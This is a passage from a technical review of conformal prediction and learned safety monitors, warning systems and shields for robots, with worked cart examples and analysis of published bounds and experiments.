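Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti also tested monitors that receive only noisy measurements of part of the state. One version predicts the label directly from recent measurements, and the other first estimates the full state. The second was usually more accurate and rejected about 9% of predictions on average, compared with 11% for the first.

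When the test states came from continuous trajectories instead of independent samples, the version that estimates the state rejected 31% of its predictions for the pendulum, up from 10%. Coverage stayed between 93% and 96% for all systems, although consecutive states are not exchangeable. Coverage probably held because the calibration data came from 850 separate trajectories rather than one long run.

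Cairoli and colleagues then simulated a faulty sensor by increasing the variance of the measurement noise to 0.25 (from 0.01 for the water tanks). Accuracy fell, the monitor caught fewer of its errors, and it rejected more predictions. They therefore suggest the rejection rate as a warning sign, but call the results preliminary. The test changed the sensors, not the dynamics, and an alarm based on a rising rejection rate has no known false-alarm rate unless the engineer adds a formal test over time.

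### A confident answer on a wet floor

Like ensemble disagreement, the network's confidence and credibility don't reveal a wet floor. For the cart cruising at 1 m/s, 0.8 m from the dock, the network predicts "safe" with 95% confidence, the highest possible with 19 calibration states, and 90% credibility. Its output is the same on the wet floor because the mode, distance and speed are the same, but there the cart needs 0.9 m to stop and hits the dock.

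More calibration states from the simulator would not help, because the simulator would label them assuming dry concrete too. Active learning would not help either. The network classifies this state as safe with high confidence, so active learning doesn't select it, and if it did, the simulator would also wrongly label it safe.

An engineer who expects wet floors can have the model allow any braking distance between the dry and wet values. The model checker then labels a state unsafe if any of those distances leads to a collision. The cart would have to approach the dock at less than about 0.8 m/s instead of 1.1 m/s, even when the floor is dry. Estimating the friction and giving it to the network as an extra input would avoid this, as long as the training states covered the full range of friction.

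### Calibration on real runs

The engineer could also calibrate on real runs by recording a state and whether the cart hit the dock in the next two seconds. The coverage guarantee would then apply to the real cart under the conditions of those runs, even if the simulator had errors that nobody had anticipated. The network could still learn from simulated labels, because the rank argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy.

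Replacing 6,000 simulated states with labeled real ones would take 6,000 independent runs. Unsafe examples require real collisions, for instance with a padded dock. If one run in 200 ended in a collision, collecting the 19 unsafe states needed for a label-conditional miss rate of 5% would take about 3,800 runs.

A real run also shows only one of the possible futures. If a pedestrian might step in front of the cart but doesn't, the run is recorded as safe, although a model checker would label the same state unsafe. Labels from real runs therefore measure how often accidents happen, not whether they are possible.

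Even real calibration data would not reflect a floor that gets wet afterwards. The outcome would reveal the change only when the cart in the example hits the dock and the true label is known to be "unsafe", with a score of 0.97 and a p-value of 0.05. The dynamics model's velocity forecasts would reveal it earlier. On the wet floor, braking reduces the cart's speed by about 0.044 m/s less per step than on a dry one. For the cart with random errors of 0.02 m/s per step, this drift exceeds the radius for multi-step forecasts after two steps of braking, on average. Braking anywhere on the wet floor would therefore give a warning before the cart came near the dock.

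## Warning systems with a guaranteed rate of missed failures

Label-conditional p-values limit the miss rate for unsafe states separately, no matter how rare those states are. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to warnings based on a dynamics model's forecast, and sets the threshold using only unsafe situations.

### Ranking a new situation among past failures

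The method uses two safety scores. The true score measures how a situation turned out, and a fixed limit separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones. For the cart, the true score could be the closest distance to a person over the next few seconds, with a limit of 1 m. The predicted score has to be available before the outcome is known, so it comes from a dynamics model, which Luo and colleagues call a simulator. The model forecasts what will happen if nobody intervenes, and the predicted score is the closest distance in that forecast.

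1. Collect independent situations in which nobody intervened, and record the forecast and the outcome of each.
2. Keep only the $M$ situations that turned out unsafe.
3. Sort their predicted scores and take the one with rank $k=\lceil (M+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, where $\epsilon$ is the accepted false-negative rate. This is the threshold.
4. In a new situation, warn if the predicted score is at or below the threshold.

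Suppose the cart came within 1 m of a person on 19 recorded runs, for which the model had forecast closest distances of 0.50, 0.55, and so on up to 1.40 m. For $\epsilon=5\%$ the rank is 19, so the cart warns whenever the forecast distance is 1.40 m or less. This threshold is 0.40 m higher than a perfect model would need, because this model forecast 1.40 m for one of the 19 runs.

The proof is the rank argument applied to failures. If the new situation is unsafe, it is one of $M+1$ exchangeable unsafe situations, so its predicted score is equally likely to hold any rank among theirs. The system stays silent only if that rank is $k+1$ or higher, and therefore

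$$P(\text{no warning}\mid\text{unsafe}) = 1-\frac{k}{M+1}\le\epsilon.$$

Tied scores can only add warnings. The calculation doesn't use safe situations, so the bound holds however rare failures are. Engineers can also collect dangerous situations on purpose, provided these resemble those the system will meet in operation.

Only unsafe examples count toward the usual minimum of $1/\epsilon-1$, so a 5% miss rate requires 19 of them. Luo and colleagues require slightly more than 19 because their algorithm in effect rounds the rank down instead of up, which adds as much as $1/(M+1)$ to the bound. In practice they recommend about 30, to keep false alarms low.

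With fewer examples, a system can keep the guarantee only by warning needlessly. Luo and colleagues prove that, for rules that use only the order of the scores, the false-alarm rate is then at least $1-(1+M)\epsilon$. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% target, this minimum is 50%. The cart could keep the guarantee by warning on a random half of its runs, and on the other half whenever the forecast distance is at most the largest among the nine unsafe examples. It would miss one in ten unsafe runs in the other half, or 5% of all unsafe runs.

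### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of recorded city driving, nuScenes and Lyft. A neural network forecast the motion of other road users. The safety score was the distance to the nearest one, adjusted so that those along the car's direction of travel counted as closer. The researchers took one trajectory from each scene, because trajectories within a scene depend on each other.

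The experiments used 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration and averaged results over 100 random splits of the data. The false-negative rate stayed within the bound, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%. However, the nuScenes calibration set had only 105 scenes, so roughly half or more of them counted as unsafe, and the test therefore gives little evidence about rare near-collisions.

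In the second experiment, a neural network used a 3D scan of an object to predict whether a robot gripper would manage to pick it up. The system used the predicted probability of success directly as the safety score, without forecasting the motion. With $\epsilon=5\%$, it missed 5% of failed grasps and gave a false alarm on 11% of successful ones. With $\epsilon=10\%$, the figures were 10% and 4%.

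The researchers then replaced the network's output with random numbers. The false-negative rate still met its bound, but the system warned on 90 to 95% of successful grasps. The bound therefore holds whatever the quality of the dynamics model or classifier, but that quality affects how often the system warns needlessly.

### Calibrating on normal runs

Failures are often too rare or too costly to collect, so many detectors use only successful runs for calibration. This limits the rate of false alarms, as with the alarm on each run's largest error, but does not bound the share of failures that the detector misses.

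| Calibration runs | Rate with a guarantee | Fewest runs for 5% | Result with a useless random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Missed failures | 19 unsafe | 5% of failures missed, 95% false alarms |
| Normal | False alarms | 19 normal | 5% false alarms, 95% of failures missed |

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, take the second approach. Their method, FAIL-Detect, monitors robots that have learned a task by imitating human demonstrations. Its best score, logpZO, uses a network trained to turn camera features and robot states from successful demonstrations into standard normal noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce longer noise vectors, so the score is the vector's squared length, which measures how unusual an observation is rather than how wrong a forecast was.

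The alarm threshold varies over the run because some phases of a task produce higher scores than others. Xu and colleagues average the score curves of some of the successful runs, then find the largest scaled deviation from this average in each remaining run. A quantile of those deviations sets the height of the threshold curve. Each of these runs contributes one number, as in the method with a single score for the whole horizon, so the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs.

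The tests covered nine scores on four simulated tasks, including hanging a tool and passing a hammer between two arms, and on two tasks with real two-armed robots, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Some tests added an unfamiliar condition, such as a camera that moved 10 cm during the run or a towel of a new colour. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. A detector with 76% balanced accuracy that raises no alarm on 95% of successes catches only 57% of failures.

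logpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation. An earlier method that measures how much successive action plans disagree was among the best three in 9 of 16, but it usually raised its alarm later than a successful run would have finished. It also took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO.

Xu and colleagues use the plain 95% quantile without the conformal correction, so their false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately. This hardly matters in simulation for the policies calibrated on more than 500 runs. The real-robot experiments used at most 23 runs to set the height of the curve. With 23 runs, the plain quantile is the 22nd smallest deviation, which a normal run exceeds with probability 2/24, or 8.3%. Five of the eight hardware thresholds used only 12 to 18 runs, too few to guarantee a 5% rate even with the correction.

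The detector for two-armed cable robots by Ward and colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale. They describe the threshold as the plain 85% quantile of seven normal runs, which is the sixth smallest score. A new normal run exceeds it with probability 2/8, or 25%, not the intended 15%. The measured false-alarm rate for the world model's predicted spread was 12%, but its standard deviation across splits was 17 percentage points, too large to tell whether the detector meets the target.

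The density score logpZO came second in the comparison. Simpler scores did much worse than the world model's predicted spread. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, caught 46% of failures from its reconstruction error. A measure of how smoothly the robot moved caught 25%, about the same as random scores. In one failed run, the predicted spread rose sharply while the grippers still held the cable, and fell back to normal after the cable had dropped out of view. Using the highest score of the run preserves that warning.

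### One warning system and the average one

Like ordinary coverage, the guarantee for missed failures is an average over calibration sets, so a particular warning system may miss failures at more than the target rate. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of Luo and colleagues' method in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. On a toy problem with a 5% target, the average false-negative rate met the target, but many individual warning systems exceeded it.

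The false-negative rate varies with the calibration sample, and the Beta distribution of coverage gives the size of this variation. If the cart warns whenever its score is below the largest of 19 independent unsafe scores, its long-run false-negative rate exceeds 5% with probability $0.95^{19}$, or 38%. Luo and colleagues report variances of 0.001 to 0.0024 for the false-negative rate on the Lyft data and call them very low. The corresponding standard deviations are 3 to 5 percentage points, as large as the smaller target rates, although part of this variation comes from the limited test data.

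Farid and colleagues use probably approximately correct (PAC) Bayes theory, which bounds the error of almost every system trained this way. It works with a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network. The engineer first chooses a prior distribution without using the $N$ training runs, then uses those runs to choose a posterior. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training runs,

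$$\text{expected error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. A posterior that moves far from the prior to fit the training runs pays for it with a looser bound. The error counts missed failures and false alarms together, and covers whole runs, each of which counts as one independent example. The guarantee is for the average network under the posterior, so the robot draws a network at random for each new environment.

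The bound needs far more data than conformal calibration. With $\delta=5\%$, it takes about 1,500 runs to get the square root down to five percentage points, even if the posterior equals the prior. For a drone that flies past obstacles using a depth camera, Farid and colleagues trained the prior on 10,000 simulated environments and the posterior on 10,000 more. With obstacles in random places, the drone crashed in 25% of simulated flights. The bound on the failure predictor's error was 12.8%, and the measured error was 10.1%. With extra obstacles hidden behind others, the drone crashed in 51% of flights, the bound was 15.4%, and the measured error was 12.5%. The predictor missed no failures in 30 flights with a real drone, 15 in each setting.

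Minimising a bound on total error can produce a predictor that never warns. In the toy problem, a robot observes a number drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and fails if this number plus unobserved noise from the same range is at least 1. The robot fails 12.5% of the time, but failure is never more likely than success, whatever number it observes, so the predictor with the smallest total error always predicts success. Farid and colleagues therefore also derive bounds that weight the two kinds of error separately, which lets them accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed failures.

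For a fixed score and independent data, a short calculation is enough to limit the fraction of bad conformal predictors, although this has been described as non-trivial. Using the largest of 59 unsafe scores as the warning threshold gives a false-negative rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. This causes more false alarms, since the average false-negative rate falls to 1 in 60. Luo and colleagues use a cruder inequality that would require about 600 examples for this kind of guarantee. The PAC-Bayes method remains useful when the engineer wants to train the predictor under a guarantee and can simulate thousands of failures.

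### Checking at every step

The methods so far rank one score per situation, but a monitor on a moving robot checks many times during a run. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated checks do not raise the rate of missed failures.

A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one at the first moment it looks unsafe. The state at that moment is the run's error state, and a run that the person never stops has none. The system learns a region around the $N$ collected error states and warns whenever the robot enters it:

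1. For each error state, find the distance $\alpha_i$ to its nearest neighbour among the other error states.
2. Take the conformal threshold $r$ of these distances, with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$.
3. Warn in any state that lies within $r$ of an error state.

No separate calibration set is necessary. If each error state's score is its distance to the nearest other error state, including the new one, then the new state's score is exchangeable with the old ones. Including the new state can only shorten the old states' distances, so leaving it out gives a threshold at least as large. The region therefore still contains the new error state with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

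The theorem for whole runs follows in one more step. If a run becomes unsafe without a warning, the system gave no warning at the error state. The probability that an unsafe run gets no warning is therefore at most the probability of no warning at the error state, which is at most $\epsilon$. If 4% of the cart's runs become unsafe and $\epsilon=5\%$, at most 0.2% of all runs become unsafe without a warning.

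Repeated checks add false alarms because a safe run gives the system many chances to warn, and the theorem doesn't limit the number of false alarms. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an early warning, since the first one may come at the error state. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state several steps before the failure as the error state. If the labels mark the state one second before the cart comes too close to a person, the theorem guarantees a warning by that moment in at least 95% of unsafe runs.

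In simulation, a neural network steered a quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The warning system measured distances between compressed images and subtracted the distance to the nearest safe-flight image, which reduces false alarms and keeps the guarantee. With 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights for fitting, the average rate of missed failures over 20 random splits was below the target for all four compression methods. The two simplest methods, based on principal component analysis, gave the fewest false alarms.

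### Acting on a warning

The bound describes what would happen without intervention. Once the robot or its operator responds to warnings, the failures that remain come from a different distribution.

If the cart brakes at every warning and always stops in time, the only unsafe runs left are those with a forecast distance above 1.40 m. An engineer who recalibrates on these alone gets a higher threshold, perhaps 1.70 m, and the next unsafe runs all have forecast distances above 1.70 m. Each recalibration adds false alarms, although the model and the floor are unchanged. Farid and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating every flight their predictor had stopped, with the predictor switched off, to see whether the drone would have crashed.

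The bound fails completely if a planner treats the warning region as an obstacle, because the robot never enters the region and any failure that still occurs happens without a warning. Feldman and colleagues tried this in simulation with a quadcopter whose planner didn't know about four obstacles. Avoiding the region only reduced crashes from 52% of flights to 32%, and the remaining crashes clustered near the corners of the obstacles.

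Their alternative follows the planner until its plan enters the warning region, then switches to a backup controller that steers towards an earlier safe flight. The bound still applies up to the first warning, as it does for a monitor that stops the cart at its first miss. Crashes fell to 14% (7 of 50 flights). With $\epsilon=10\%$, crashes without a warning should make up at most 5.2% of flights on average, so the crash rate also depends on how well the backup controller works after a warning.

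### A change in the dynamics

The bound can still hold after the dynamics change if unsafe situations produce similar scores. Suppose a wet floor doubles the number of unsafe runs, but the forecast distances in those runs have the same distribution as before. The system still misses at most 5% of unsafe runs, although the share of all runs that become unsafe without a warning can double, from 0.2% to 0.4%.

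A wet floor is more likely to cause failures that the model forecasts as safe. In the earlier wet-floor run, the model forecast a closest distance of 1.5 m, but the cart came within 0.9 m. Because the forecast was above the 1.40 m threshold, the cart would have given no warning. If every unsafe wet-floor run is like this one, the system misses all of them, and adding more unsafe examples from the dry floor would not help.

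Feldman and colleagues' system scores the robot's measured state, so a wrong forecast doesn't directly affect the score. But the states that lead to failure may change. On a wet floor, for example, they include a cart moving at 1 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the dock, and the old error states may include nothing similar. Feldman and colleagues show that the loss of coverage depends on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states. If only the frequency of each known type of failure changes, this distance is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in their proportions.

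In a test, changing where the quadcopter started changed how often it hit each of two groups of obstacles. When the calibration data included crashes into both groups, even with only a quarter from one of them, the rate of missed failures stayed near the 5% target for every mixture of the two. When one group was missing from the data, the rate rose steadily as crashes into that group became more common.

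Detectors calibrated on normal runs also lose their guarantee when conditions change, but in the robot tests they usually raised too many alarms. When Xu and colleagues kept the thresholds from familiar conditions and gave the robots a crumpled or differently coloured towel, most scores flagged many successful runs as failures, in some cases nearly all of them. An engineer can run a test of the dynamics model's errors, such as a conformal martingale, alongside the failure warnings. An alarm from that test is a reason to stop relying on the 5% bound, even if the warning system has given no warning.

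Luo and colleagues argue that recalibrating after a change is practical because about 50 unsafe examples are enough. That may be true in a simulator that reproduces the new conditions. On real floors, collecting that many could again take thousands of runs, and the old threshold would have no guarantee in the meantime.

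## Shields that act on measured model error

A shield picks the next action itself, whereas a warning system leaves it to an operator or a backup controller. Several recent shields adjust their caution based on the learned model's measured errors. They differ mainly in which error they measure.

### Inferring friction while driving

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, build a shield for robots whose friction, mass, damping or gravity varies between episodes and that have no sensor for these quantities. Their dynamics model, called a function encoder, is a weighted sum of neural networks:

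$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

Kwon and colleagues train the networks $g_i$ in advance on runs with many different hidden parameters. During operation, the robot changes only the weights $b_i$, refitting them to its recent transitions by least squares. This is fast because it only requires inverting a $k \times k$ matrix. The policy also receives the weights as an input.

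Suppose the cart's model has a single network, which outputs the velocity change that a command causes on dry concrete. It predicts that full braking slows the cart by 0.1 m/s per step. On the wet floor, the cart slows by only 0.056 m/s per step, so the fit lowers the weight on the network's output from 1 to 0.56. With this weight, the model predicts the correct stopping distance of 0.9 m. Enlarging the threshold would only have widened the margin around the old prediction.

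At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that is more than the robot could cover in one step, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked.
2. Otherwise, it draws several candidate actions from the policy.
3. It predicts the next state for each candidate, using the current weights.
4. It gives each candidate a safety score, which is the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, minus the required distance, minus $2\Gamma_t$. Here $\Gamma_t$ is a threshold on the model's one-step error from adaptive conformal inference, with a 2% target miss rate.
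5. It picks at random among the few highest-scoring candidates with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the highest one.

The margin is $2\Gamma_t$ because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could each be wrong by up to $\Gamma_t$. Suppose a cart is 0.30 m from a pallet and must stay at least 0.10 m away. Three candidate commands have predicted distances of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.18 m. With $\Gamma_t = 0.05$ m, their scores are 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02 m, so the shield rejects the third. If recent errors raise $\Gamma_t$ to 0.08 m, all three scores are negative, and the cart takes the first command because its score is highest.

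### When no candidate is safe

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of steps with a safety violation. If each prediction error stays within $\Gamma_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, that share is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

In the proof, $\bar\epsilon$ is the average probability that no action passes the safety check. With $\delta = 2\%$, the bound is 2% if some action always passes, 6.9% if none passes on one step in 20, and 51% if none passes on half the steps. As $\bar\epsilon$ approaches 1, the bound approaches 100%. The theorem itself guarantees only that the inequality holds for some $\bar\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, which is always true because $\bar\epsilon = 1$ satisfies it.

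The theorem also assumes coverage at every step, but adaptive conformal inference guarantees it only as a long-run average. A slightly weaker bound holds without this assumption. A violation can occur only if the prediction error exceeds $\Gamma_t$ (a miss) or no candidate has a positive score, so the long-run violation rate is at most the miss rate $\delta$ plus $\bar\epsilon$. Unlike the original proof, this argument doesn't require the miss rate to be the same on steps with and without a safe action. With $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=10\%$, the bound is 12% instead of 11.8%.

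However, the adaptive rule can itself raise $\bar\epsilon$, because no action has a positive score while the threshold is infinite. If a fault makes the model error exceed every finite threshold, a rule with a 2% target sets the threshold to infinity on 98% of steps, and the two terms add up to 100%.

A short look-ahead also leads to steps where no action is safe. Suppose the cart approaches the loading dock at 1 m/s on dry concrete, and the only required distance is $2\Gamma_t = 0.1$ m. At 0.35 m from the dock, every command leaves the cart about 0.25 m away one step later, so all candidates pass, even though the cart needs 0.5 m to stop. Two steps later, at 0.15 m, no candidate passes and the cart can't avoid the dock. Kwon and colleagues usually look only one or two steps ahead, because longer rollouts compound the model's errors and take more computing time.

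### Results in Safety Gymnasium

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in the simulator Safety Gymnasium. Two kinds of robot had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding safety violations. In each training episode, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction were between 0.3 and 1.7 times their usual values. The test episodes had more obstacles and used multipliers outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5.

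The full method combines the shield with a training penalty on actions whose neighbours have a high expected long-run cost. Kwon and colleagues report that it gave the best balance of reward and safety in training and in unfamiliar test episodes, even though the competing algorithms received the true hidden parameters as input. The function encoder predicted next states about as accurately as networks that received the true parameters.

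The detailed results are less clear. The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation for the base algorithm (RCPO) and for the full method with 5, 10, 20 or 50 candidate actions. Each value is an average over three training runs.

| Task | RCPO | Full method, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 2.50 | 1.96 to 2.34 |
| Point robot, button | 1.69 | 1.58 to 2.43 |
| Point robot, push | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.90 |
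| Point robot, circle | 2.47 | 1.38 to 2.16 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 1.84 to 2.65 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.52 to 1.99 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.86 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28 to 1.88 |

The full method had fewer violations than RCPO in 19 of the 32 combinations and more in the other 13. Kwon and colleagues find that the number of candidates has no consistent effect. They attribute this to prediction errors, since an inaccurate model may give an unsafe action a high safety score.

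With another base algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, the violation rate for the point robot driving in a circle fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the change to training alone reduced it to 2.2%, so the shield contributed little, if anything. On the car's goal task, the violation rate was between 3.4% and 3.8%, no better than the original 3.4%. The full method took 5 to 45% more time per episode, and the safety check ran on 7 to 29% of steps.

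### Safety values from a world model

Other filters avoid a short look-ahead by learning a safety value, which measures how close the system will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. For the cart, the value could be the distance left to the dock after braking as hard as possible. At 0.35 m from the dock and 1 m/s, the value is $0.35-0.5=-0.15$ m, so a filter using it would have braked earlier.

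When the robot observes the world through cameras, researchers train the value function in the latent space of a world model, using trajectories that the model generates. At each step, the filter predicts the next latent state for the proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy trained to keep the value high takes over. Errors in the world model carry over to both the value function and the fallback policy. Three recent filters use different signals to try to compensate for them.

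| Filter | Signal | Use of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Disagreement among an ensemble of predictors | Treat high disagreement as a failure when learning the safety value |
| ACoFi | Safety value lower than the value function expected | Raise the limit that the value must exceed |
| *When World Models Lie* | Distance between the predicted and observed latent states | Use the lowest value among latent states near the prediction |

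### Ensemble disagreement

UNISafe is the method of Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They train $K$ networks to imitate the world model's latent predictions. Each outputs a normal distribution $\hat f_k$, and the disagreement is

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k \hat f_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_k H(\hat f_k),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. Noise alone therefore doesn't raise the score.

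Seo and colleagues set the limit on $u$ by conformal calibration over whole runs, scoring each run by a high quantile of its disagreement values. The calibration runs all come from familiar conditions, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. The value function treats any state above the limit as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to steer the robot away before it reaches unfamiliar situations.

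In simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions. The task policy alone failed in 41% of runs. LatentSafe, a filter that uses only a learned safety value, reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. The share of runs that ended with neither success nor failure rose from 1% to 8%. A variant that didn't separate disagreement from noise failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

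In a simulated driving task, the value function detected 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

Disagreement depends only on the current latent state and the action, not on the outcome of the step. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be biased even in familiar conditions, and that the separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty. They also assume no unknown disturbances during operation. *Biased Dreams* (2026), by Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, is about the limits of such uncertainty estimates in latent-space models. *When World Models Lie*, by John Cao and Somil Bansal, cites it for the point that disagreement can stay low while predictions are systematically wrong.

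### Consistency of the safety value

ACoFi, a 2026 method by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, uses the safety value as feedback. As Cao and Bansal describe it, the score is the amount by which the expected value of the chosen action exceeds an updated estimate made one step later, or zero if it does not exceed it. An adaptive conformal quantile of these scores raises the threshold for accepting actions.

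This signal can reveal a wet floor if the value function is otherwise accurate. Suppose the cart starts braking at 1 m/s, 0.8 m from the dock. The learned value is 0.30 m, and on dry concrete it would stay constant while the cart brakes. On the wet floor, the cart is still moving at 0.944 m/s one step later, and the value function gives 0.257 m. The score is the difference, 0.043 m.

But the score depends on the learned value function at both moments. If that function is wrong about the states the robot now enters, its two estimates can agree while both are too optimistic. Cao and Bansal therefore describe the score as a measure of self-consistency.

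### Observed prediction error

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's latent prediction error at every step. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$. The filter then searches the ball around the next predicted state for the lowest safety value,

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})} V(z),$$

and uses it in place of $V(\hat z_{t+1})$. The cap $q_{\max}$ comes from calibration runs and keeps the search near latent states the encoder could plausibly produce. At the start of a run, when there are few errors to go on, the filter uses the whole capped radius.

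The search allows for an error in the next state, but not for the model's errors after that. Suppose the cart cruises at 1 m/s on the wet floor, 0.8 m from the dock, after earlier braking produced an error of 0.044 m/s. The predicted next distance is 0.7 m, which gives a value of 0.20 m. The worst velocity in the ball, 1.044 m/s, lowers the value to 0.155 m, so the filter lets the cart continue. The true value is −0.2 m, because the cart needs 0.9 m to stop on the wet floor and the learned value function assumes dry concrete for the whole braking distance. The radius would have to be more than four times the measured error to make the value negative.

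An engineer can compensate by raising the limit on the value, but the measured one-step error doesn't show how far to raise it. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it has no formal safety guarantee.

### A slippery patch

Cao and Bansal first compared the three signals on a simulated car that uses images to avoid obstacles. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs without slippery areas. In the test, the car entered a slippery area at step 10 and moved 1.5 times as fast inside it.

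Ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle, and its score, mapped over positions and headings, did not differ noticeably between the slippery region and the rest. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, and that car also crashed. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region, and the filter that used it steered the car away in time.

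This single example was chosen to isolate the effect and doesn't give a detection rate. The ensemble's result should still generalise to similar changes, such as a wet floor, because its inputs look normal in those cases too.

### Trials on a robot arm

Cao and Bansal next tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Under familiar conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and about as many successes as the other methods.

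They then created mismatch by changing the model's time step from 0.1 s to 0.2 s or 0.05 s, or by giving it camera images up to four steps old. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. However, more runs ended in neither success nor failure, because the filter pulled the arm back from the vase and the task policy had not learned to continue from there.

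UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in this test, but many of its runs were unfinished because it often classified the arm's state as unfamiliar and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is better than a toppled vase. By that standard UNISafe was the safer filter here, though a filter that never let the arm move would have no failures. Both kinds of mismatch changed the model or its inputs while the arm's physics stayed the same, so this test is less direct than the one with the slippery car.

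A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded commands from 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions, with each of four filters, for 480 replays in total. A rescue is a replay of a failed run that the filter keeps from failing.

| Condition | Rescued failures |
|---|---|
| Familiar | Many with every filter |
| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the dustpan | Many with prediction error and UNISafe, few with LatentSafe and ACoFi |
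| Images ten steps (0.67 s) old | Most with prediction error; the best other filter rescued half as many |

With old images, disagreement stayed below its threshold even though the predictions were wrong. Each condition had only 20 failed runs, so one rescue changes the rate by five percentage points. The replays also favour UNISafe, because the recorded commands continue whatever the filter does, so the arm couldn't stall as it could in the simulation. The search over the ball raised computing time from about 18 to 40 ms per step, within the 67 ms available.

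### Misses that the guarantee allows

For a run of $T$ steps, Cao and Bansal prove that the share of steps on which the prediction error exceeds the radius is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{\lambda T}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. Here $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are the target miss rate and step size of the adaptive rule. The second term accounts for errors above the cap, which exceed it on at most a share $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of steps in most runs.

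The simulated arm trials used $\alpha=0.2$, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=0.1$, $\lambda=0.05$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.05$. Over 100 steps, the last term of the bound is $0.85/5=0.17$, so the bound allows misses on up to 47% of steps and holds in at least 95% of runs. The real arm trials used $\alpha_{\text{traj}}=\alpha_{\text{cal}}=0.25$. Over 100 steps, which take about seven seconds, the bound there allows misses on up to 62% of steps and holds in at least 75% of runs.

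We can tighten the bound because the adaptive rule's working miss rate starts at 0.2 and can't fall below −0.04. The actual miss rate can therefore exceed the target by at most $0.24/5$, or 4.8 percentage points. This lowers the limits to about 35% in simulation and 50% on the real arm. Even for very long runs, the limits are still 30% and 45%.

A miss means only that the true latent state lay outside the searched ball, which need not lead to a failure. The bound also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this. A slippery patch violates it too, and if the errors there exceed the cap on every step, every step is a miss. The guarantee therefore covers familiar conditions, and only the experiments support using prediction error after a change.

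### What the encoder leaves out

All three signals depend on the encoder. If the encoder discards something that matters for safety, a prediction in latent space can be accurate while the robot heads for a collision. The filter must then either accept unsafe actions or refuse safe ones that it can't distinguish from them.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantify this trade-off. They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells, and label each transition safe or unsafe by its outcome. They define overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

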